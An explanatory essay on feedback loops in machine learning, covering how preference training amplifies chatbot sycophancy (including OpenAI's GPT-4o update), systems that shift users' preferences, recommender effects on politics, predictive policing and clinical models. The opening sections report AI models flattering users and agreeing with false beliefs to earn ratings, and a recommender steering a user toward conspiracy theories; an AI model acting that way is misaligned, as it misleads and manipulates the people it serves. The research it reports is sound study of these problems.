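OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But these trials relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded, so they were poorly suited to finding this problem. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well. It later promised to add such a test and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when trial results are good.

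The episode shows that a company can release a sycophantic model after favourable user trials. We can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

### Where does sycophancy begin?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. In this kind of training, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to score replies from those comparisons, and the developer trains the chatbot to earn higher scores. Suppose a share p of the original model's replies agree with the false belief. If agreeing replies earn a reward r₁ and corrections earn r₀, the ideal version of the training changes the share to

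p e^(βr₁) / [p e^(βr₁) + (1 − p) e^(βr₀)],

where β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If 30% of replies agree at first and agreement earns half a point more, the share rises to 41% when β is 1 and to 76% when β is 4. If corrections earn more, the share falls. If no reply agrees at first, the share stays at zero, so this process can amplify agreement but can't create it.

When rewards vary from reply to reply, the share of agreeing replies rises if their average e^(βr) is higher than that of the other replies. A few agreeing replies with very high rewards can therefore be enough to raise the share. Shapira and colleagues also derive the penalty on agreement that would stop this increase while changing the rest of the training result as little as possible.

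In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models, using three tests. In all nine comparisons, the models had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before preference training began, so there was already plenty of agreement to amplify. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the behaviour came from the initial training on large amounts of text and from the next stage, in which the model imitates example answers. The models learned from fixed datasets, so these results are weak evidence about a service that keeps retraining on its own users' ratings.

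Different kinds of sycophancy may also have different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Even models with only their initial training shifted their answers towards a claim in the question, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But these models mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected to it. Every version with later training gave way to objections more often than the model it came from. Yang and colleagues had found that models often gave way even before that later training, perhaps because the objections in their study included arguments and citations.

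Human ratings favour agreement, but only weakly on average. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three datasets. Some of this preference is harmless, because a good assistant should agree with a user who is right.

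The averages combine groups of voters with very different preferences. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. A company that trains on its own users' votes could therefore push its model towards flattery more strongly than the averages suggest, and by Shapira and colleagues' formula, harder training would amplify that push.

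Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested two other sources of inappropriate agreement. They trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one whose judge had instructions to play those values down. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement more, by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. This happened without any further training, so a developer who removed ratings from the reward would still have to deal with it.

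### Which preferences should count?

Even a developer who could measure exactly how a system changed its users would have to decide whether the change was good for them, and users may answer that differently before and after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates this at first and rates it −100, but seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is positive by the third step, so training over three or more steps favours converting him.

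Judging everything by Bob's original preferences avoids this, but that rule fails in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he came to hate it. Similarly, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system first recorded his preferences, a system following this rule would keep him one.

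Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards, and each has a serious cost.

| Standard for judging the system | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Their preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Their preferences at the start | Can lock them in, or make them miserable later |
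| The preferences they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop better ones, and can still reward influence |
| Their preferences at each moment, with any influence on those preferences forbidden | May leave the system little it can do |
| Their immediate reaction only | Still allows quick tricks, and makes the system less capable |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
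| Every set of preferences they could come to have, all of which must rate the result at least as high as doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

The last standard, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious. In Bob's case it forbids the conspiracy theories, because they go against his original preferences. But it would also forbid a music teacher from giving lessons to a child who hates practising now but would be glad of it later. The ratings in the two cases could be identical, so a formula that used only the ratings would treat them alike.

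Changing the time horizon of training doesn't solve the problem either. A recommender rewarded only for the next click will favour clickbait, even if disappointed users later stop trusting it. A longer horizon takes that loss of trust into account, but it also gives the system time to benefit from converting Bob. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Longer-term ratings might have revealed that some users regretted the flattery, but they would also have included approval from users who had come to rely on it.

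Yang and colleagues mention a backlash from people who had become dependent on GPT-4o. OpenAI should have let them keep it, judging by their preferences at the time. But some of them might have asked for a model that flattered them less before they began using it. A thumbs-up records what a user thinks after reading a reply, so OpenAI can't recover those earlier preferences from its ratings.

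## How much do recommender systems change their users?

Researchers have tested whether real feeds change people, as the one in Krueger and colleagues' simulation did, by running experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X and a copy of YouTube. Changing the algorithm often greatly changed what people saw, but the effects on their political attitudes were mostly small or too small to detect. The experiments can't capture every way a recommender system might influence people, so the total effect may be larger.

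### From ranking to retraining

A recommender system chooses which items to show each user and in what order. A video service, for example, may use a model to predict how likely a viewer is to click on each video, then rank the videos by these predictions. Some services predict several kinds of response. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

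The ranking determines which videos the viewer sees, usually the first few and perhaps some further down, so whether the viewer clicks on a video depends on its position as well as its appeal. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) approximate this by multiplying an item's appeal by n^−0.8, where n is its place in the list. By that formula, a video in tenth place needs more than six times the appeal of the video in first place to be clicked instead.

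The service logs what it showed and what the viewer clicked, then retrains the model on that log. The new model ranks the next day's videos, and the process repeats.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that videos A and B are equally appealing, so one in ten people who see either video clicks on it. All of the service's 1,000 daily visitors see the top video, but only 400 scroll down to the second. On the first day the service happens to put A on top, and from then on it puts whichever video has more clicks there.

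| Days | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 |

The gap grows by 60 clicks a day, although nobody prefers A. Even if B were twice as appealing as A, it would get only 80 clicks a day and stay in second place.

A model trained on this log would predict that 10% of visitors click A and 4% click B, and it would be right every day as long as the order stayed the same. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare performatively stable models to echo chambers because the data such a model produces never contradict it. The log is also a poor test of a rival model. Chaney and colleagues point out that evaluations on old logs favour systems similar to the one that produced them, so a new model that put B first would look worse than one that copied the old order.

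If the service knows that only 40% of visitors reach the second position, it can count each click there as 2.5 clicks, and the two videos then have equal weighted counts. In preliminary simulations, Chaney and colleagues found that this kind of weighting could make recommendations more useful to users. But weighting can't help a video that nobody has seen, because that video has no clicks to weight.

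### Three explanations for the same clicks

Even a log without position bias can't show whether a system has changed anyone. Suppose 1,000 viewers each click on one video a day, and the share of clicks on political videos rises from a fifth to a third over a year.

The service may simply have learned what people like. Perhaps 333 viewers enjoyed political videos all along, but the old model showed such videos to only 200 of them. Or it may have changed people's tastes, so that 133 viewers who used to prefer other videos now prefer politics. Or it may have driven people away. If 400 of the 800 viewers who preferred other videos left, the 200 who preferred politics would make up a third of the remaining 600. This would show up as a fall in total clicks, unless new viewers with the same mix of tastes had replaced those who left.

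Researchers can separate these explanations by giving a random group of users a different feed and later surveying both groups, including anyone who has stopped using the service. If the groups were alike at the start and their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is due to the feed.

### What simulations predict

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed, with ten new items arriving each round. They compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained every round on all the data so far. They matched each user with the most similar other user and measured how much the two's choices overlapped, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

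When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every recommender except one that ranked items at random pushed the overlap above that level, without improving users' choices to match. The users who got the least value from their choices had generally become the most like their nearest neighbour. A recommender can therefore make people's behaviour more alike, and worse for some of them, even if it doesn't change their tastes.

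Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change. In their simulation, a user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)).

Suppose a click raises the user's interest by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. The average change is δ(2p − 1). If μ is 1, the user clicks 73% of the time and interest tends to rise, while if μ is −1, the user clicks 27% of the time and interest tends to fall. Jiang and colleagues prove that under rules like these, interest rises or falls without limit if the service keeps displaying the item, which they call degeneracy.

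A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn them from clicks, because it always chose items the user already liked. Even showing items at random led to degeneracy, though slowly. To prevent it, Jiang and colleagues suggest adding new items at a steady rate and limiting how often each one appears. This would not help much if the user is interested in a whole category, such as conspiracy theories, since a new conspiracy video would feed the same interest.

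The result depends on the assumption that nothing pulls interest back. Suppose δ is 0.01 and that after each display, boredom also moves the user's interest 1% of the way back to its starting value. Interest then never moves more than 1 unit from where it started, however often the item appears. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the way real users' interests develop is usually unknown, so their theorem can't show how common degeneracy is.

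### What the algorithm adds to a feed

Milli and colleagues measured how Twitter's ranking changed what people saw. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. A standard deviation measures how widely values vary. In a bell-shaped distribution, a value that rises 0.47 standard deviations from the middle ends up above 68% of the others, and one that rises 0.12 ends up above 55%.

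Readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading tweets the algorithm chose. They liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed, although they slightly preferred its selection overall. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor measure of which political tweets people wanted.

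Asking people what they want might not reduce division either. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

These ratings measure reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes. To look for lasting changes, researchers have to alter people's feeds for longer.

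### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for about three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that their polarization, knowledge of the news and political participation did not change significantly. Removing reshared posts from people's feeds had no significant effect on polarization either.

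*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment, with 23,377 users, that tested the idea that feeds act as echo chambers. For three months, Facebook showed one group fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Such posts made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Users shown fewer like-minded posts did not spend significantly less time on Facebook, and they were more likely to engage with the ones they did see.

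None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party) and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, and seven of their eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried making recommendations more one-sided on a website they built to look like YouTube. They ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Some people got two recommendations that agreed with the last video and two that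 opposed it, while others got three that agreed and one that opposed. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average.

Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. The slant also changed moderates' viewing time in two cases, adding 7.3 minutes in one and cutting 4.9 minutes in the other.

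Most measures of attitudes did not change detectably. The two exceptions, both in one minimum-wage experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 towards conservative views on a 0-to-1 scale. The first video, which participants could not choose, did have some detectable effects on moderates' opinions. The method could therefore detect persuasion, which makes the weak results for recommendations more convincing.

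The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations radicalise people by becoming steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect on attitudes than sequences that stayed at the same level. This is evidence against a fast rabbit hole on that topic, but one session can't show what happens over months.

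### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. The extension targeted hostile posts directly instead of changing how many posts came from each side. A language model identified political posts that expressed several antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, such as support for political violence. Participants used X normally for three days. For the next week, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

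People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warming and 0.2 to 4.8 for the cooling.

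Adding hostile posts may have more effect than removing the same number. The extension moved down an average of 85 posts a day in one experiment and added 11 in the other, yet the changes in warmth were about the same size. The intervals are so wide that this is only a hint, but it matters for the Facebook result because Nyhan and colleagues avoided increasing anyone's like-minded posts for ethical reasons. They note that an increase might polarise people more than a decrease depolarises them.

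The reordering also changed how angry and sad people felt while using X, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but these differences were gone in the survey after the experiment. Reposts, likes and time on the platform did not change significantly. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience, so few of them could have guessed which answers the researchers expected.

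### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why switching an algorithm off may do little. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching it on and switching it off separately.

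| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

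Only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Switching it on made people use X more and shifted some of their political views, but it did not detectably change which party they supported or how satisfied they were with their lives.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the lasting effect to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so people who later turn the algorithm off keep seeing posts from accounts it introduced. An experiment that starts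 at that point therefore finds no change.

Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed respond differently to an algorithm from people who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues found that the results held after adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences, but they could not adjust for personality. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

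Their explanation would also fit the results of experiments in which people left a platform and so also stopped seeing the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In a 2020 study of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some participants deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

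### Why attitudes move less than feeds

A large change in a feed may only slightly change what a person hears about politics. In the Facebook experiment, people saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw was about politics. If that share applied to the missing posts, people lost three or four political posts a day. They still heard about politics from television, friends and other websites. Some people also replace what they lose. Iyer reports that people who moved to chronological feeds spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

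Short experiments also miss effects that build up slowly, and researchers can't estimate the long-term effect by multiplying a short-term result. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down, people's warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees in a week on a 100-degree scale. At that rate, it would rise by about 110 degrees in a year. The effect must therefore level off or fade at some point, and a week's data can't show when.

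Influence can also spread from one user to another. Suppose an algorithm raises people's hostility by 1 point through their own feeds, and by 4 points through friends, journalists and politicians whose own feeds affected them. Someone who switches to a chronological feed avoids only the 1 point, so an experiment comparing them with people who kept the algorithm would find an effect of 1 point when the total is 5. Nobody has measured the real size of either effect.

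*Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* explains that ordinary users repeat whatever earns them attention. Video makers do the same when they switch to longer videos because an algorithm favours them. If angry posts spread further, people will write more of them, and some of those posts will reach readers who use a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their comparison understate the algorithm's effect. Liu and colleagues kept the supply of videos largely fixed, so their experiments leave out any change in what people produce.

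The algorithm may also have had most of its effect before the study began, as the accounts people followed on X suggest. Nyhan and colleagues looked for this by comparing how recent and long-standing Facebook users responded, and found no evidence of a difference. But if most of the influence happens in someone's first few weeks, a user of two years and a user of ten would respond alike.

Finally, some attitudes are harder to move than others. Many people have supported the same party for decades, but have weaker views on a new investigation or a foreign war. This may be why Gauthier and colleagues found effects on current issues but not on partisanship.

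### Substantial or modest?

The case that feeds influence people substantially can start with X, where an algorithm used by millions of people moved opinions by about 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks. The accounts people followed because of the algorithm could go on influencing them. If people were evenly divided on a question, a shift of that size would move about 5 in every 100 from one side to the other, enough to change the result of many close votes. The week-long experiment by Piccardi and colleagues showed that about a dozen extra posts a day can affect how people feel about their opponents, and most participants noticed nothing. None of these figures include effects that spread between users or changes in what creators post.

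Someone who thinks the influence is modest can reply that the 5-in-100 figure is an average over people who had chosen a chronological feed, which most X users had not. Facebook's much larger experiment found almost no effect, even though it removed a third of the like-minded posts from people's feeds. People also look for views they agree with. On the copy of YouTube, participants chose videos from their own side more often than chance, even when the recommendations were balanced. Spillovers and adaptation by creators might make the total effect larger, but nobody has measured these effects, so they are weak evidence for a large total.

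The evidence on individuals' political attitudes over a few weeks better supports the modest view. Changing a feed's algorithm is unlikely to radicalise most users quickly, but the X experiment makes it hard to claim that algorithms have no political effect. The size of the effect on a whole society over several years is unknown, because everyone in these studies lived among people who were still using the ordinary feeds.

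The experiments mostly measured opinions about parties and policies, so they also provide little evidence about the kind of change Jiang and colleagues modelled, in which someone who likes one sort of video gradually loses interest in everything else. A recommender could narrow a person's taste in music while their politics stayed the same, and none of these surveys would have detected it.

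## What happens when a prediction decides where to look and whom to help?

A video service has no clicks on videos it never displayed, and a police department has few records of crime on streets it rarely patrols. Hospitals do record what happens to every patient, but if a high risk score led doctors to treat someone, the record describes that person's health after treatment. In each case, comparing the predictions with the records can give a wrong estimate of the model's accuracy.

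### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but records list 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. Each day, the department sends its only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds and records one crime wherever it goes.

| Days of patrols | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B | A's share |
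|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| 100 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 365 | 425 | 40 | 91% |

If a model predicted every day that the next recorded crime would be in A, it would always be right, even if B had five times as much crime as A, because nobody goes to B to find it.

If the department divided its patrols in proportion to the records, A would get about 60% of the patrols and 60% of the new records. Its share would stop growing, but the original error would remain.

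Records of some crimes depend heavily on what police look for. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites a study of New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after police changed their enforcement strategy.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. PredPol, one of the largest US vendors of crime-prediction software, had adapted the algorithm from earthquake models. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk in the same place above its long-run average.

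Police in Oakland had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac estimated actual drug use by applying a national health survey to a simulated population with the city's demographics, and found that it was spread fairly evenly across the city. When they ran a predictive policing algorithm on police records for each day of 2011, it targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

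In that result, the algorithm reproduced a bias already in its data. To simulate a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other areas kept widening.

The 20% was an assumption, and no Oakland officer was following these predictions. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol also objected that it doesn't predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The objection is a good reason not to apply the Oakland figures to PredPol's customers. But it also supports Lum and Isaac's broader point, since the company was avoiding data that depend on where police choose to look.

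### How fast does the loop run away?

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents police records as an urn of coloured balls, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

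If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level whose probabilities depend only on the starting balls. Starting from 60 red and 40 black, the share ends between 50% and 70% in about 19 runs out of 20. Collecting more data doesn't bring it to the correct figure of 50%.

If the crime rates differ at all, the officer eventually goes only to the district with more crime. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other. Dividing visits in proportion to crime would give the second district 52% of them, but in the urn model its share approaches 100% because its balls multiply slightly faster and this advantage compounds.

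This can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour and grows at its average rates, it will hold more than a trillion balls before 90% of them belong to the second district. The loop concentrates patrols much faster if old records count for less over time, as they do in PredPol's algorithm. In a simulation based on the Oakland data, Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the area with the most drug crime, although its crime rate justified only 56.7% of them.

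They also propose a correction. If police visit A on 90% of days and B on 10%, the department should discard 90% of the crimes officers find in A and 10% of those they find in B. If every visit finds one crime, 1,000 days produce 900 crimes in A and 100 in B, and the department keeps 90 from each. In simulations, this brought the division of patrols close to the right one, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy. The correction can't help a department that never visits B, because officers find no crimes there.

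Adding residents' crime reports to the data also weakens the loop. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates, the formula in the same paper gives the busier Oakland area 59.9% of patrols, only about three percentage points too many. But residents' reports can be biased too. Isaac cites a study of Milwaukee which found that minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. A model trained on those calls would have underestimated crime in the neighbourhoods that had stopped trusting the police.

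### What happened on real patrols

Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received daily maps of 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. Each day, the department chose at random whether to use a map from an algorithm or one from a human analyst. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but more crime happened there. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

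This is evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more biased than analysts did, but only weak evidence against a long-run feedback loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial didn't examine where patrols went after the algorithm had been in use for a long time. Crimes recorded on the algorithm's days could also influence the analysts' later maps, so a loop might have affected both groups. The Markup (2021) notes that the study came from PredPol's founders.

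*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) has more direct evidence on how patrols change the data. In November 2019, a large US police department that used PredPol added two kinds of burglary to its predictions, which changed the areas on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old target areas in the background, so Jabri could compare areas officers had been told to patrol with similar areas they would have been told to patrol without the change.

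Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas per shift, or nearly 30%, and crime did not appear to move to neighboring areas. For these crimes, the feedback loop should limit itself, because a successful patrol lowers the area's future risk score. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the evidence was weak, probably because officers have to be present to notice them. Reports of gunshots, which the software also used as data, rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 areas. Whether the loop limits or reinforces itself therefore depends on which crimes go into the model.

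The target areas also changed often. Over about nine months, the software selected 48% of them for fewer than six day shifts and 83% for thirty or fewer. In a runaway loop, it would have kept selecting the same areas, although patrols could still have been moving around within one neighbourhood.

The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) examined more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions and found that, over longer periods, the software did send police more to some kinds of neighbourhood, which differed persistently from the rest in race and income. A feedback loop could produce such differences, but so could unequal crime rates or unequal reporting.

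Returning to simpler methods wouldn't necessarily help. Semsar and colleagues used real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore under PredPol's algorithm and under traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recent crime has been densest. Both developed feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm was more accurate on average and usually fairer between Black and White neighbourhoods, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions, the loop sent more police to White neighbourhoods.

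Patrols may also have too little effect on crime to create much of a feedback loop. In a Philadelphia trial that the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) describes, marked police cars in predicted areas did not change violent crime and cut property crime by 31%, which amounted to three fewer crimes in three months across three patrolled areas.

### Patients who recover and patients who go untreated

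When a warning leads to successful treatment, retraining the model can undo the benefit. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% chance of returning to hospital within a month. The hospital arranges follow-up care for everyone above 30%, which halves the risk, so only 20 return. The model now seems to have overestimated their risk by a factor of two. If it is retrained on these outcomes, it could give similar patients a 20% risk, and they would no longer qualify for the follow-up care that lowered it.

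If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will give similar patients a score of 20%. They will no longer qualify for follow-up care, and 40 in 100 will return to the hospital. After the next retraining, patients like them will qualify again, and the cycle will repeat. To avoid this, the hospital could record who received follow-up care and train the model to predict what would happen without that care.

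In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems to simulate the effects of retraining a predictive model. They set the model to identify 90% of the patients who would die, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. After one retraining on data in which doctors had acted on its warnings, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. The loss depended on how often doctors followed the warnings and how well the treatment worked.

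One model can also spoil the data for another. Vaid and colleagues found that a model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when they trained it after the hospital had started using a model for kidney injury. They found no updating method that worked in every case, and suggested that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model's predictions. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining can still produce a stable model if the model's influence is weak enough, but a stable model may give low scores to patients who are safe only because they receive treatment.

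A harmful prediction can look like a success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer because of the side effects. The centre builds a model to predict survival and continues radiotherapy only for the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

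Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. Without it, 60 of the slow group still survive, but only 20 of the fast group do. The new policy therefore causes 20 extra deaths within six months.

Medical researchers often judge such models by the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the policy has widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

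Conversely, a model that helps patients can score worse once doctors use it. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. Doctors who previously treated nobody start treating the high-risk group, and heart attacks in that group fall to 25. The AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.54, and a hospital that looked only at this number might abandon a model that had prevented 15 heart attacks.

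Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting with one treatment and two groups of patients in fixed proportions. "High-risk" here means likely to have the bad outcome.

| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
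| Nobody | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

So the same change in accuracy can mean opposite things, depending on how doctors treated patients before. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or nobody, so the table is more useful as a warning than as a test.

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is more informative in this setting. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has had no effect on outcomes. Either doctors made the same treatment decisions as before, or they changed them only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. At the cancer centre, the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would survive, but only 20% did. The prediction describes survival under the old policy, so the shortfall shows that deploying the model harmed these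 patients.

That inference fails if anything else changed at the same time, such as a new drug or sicker patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get access to the model, then comparing patient outcomes between caregivers with and without access.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Acting on a prediction doesn't guarantee that the outcome will change. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts whether each middle-school student will graduate on time, so that schools can help those at risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of data and found that it accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out.

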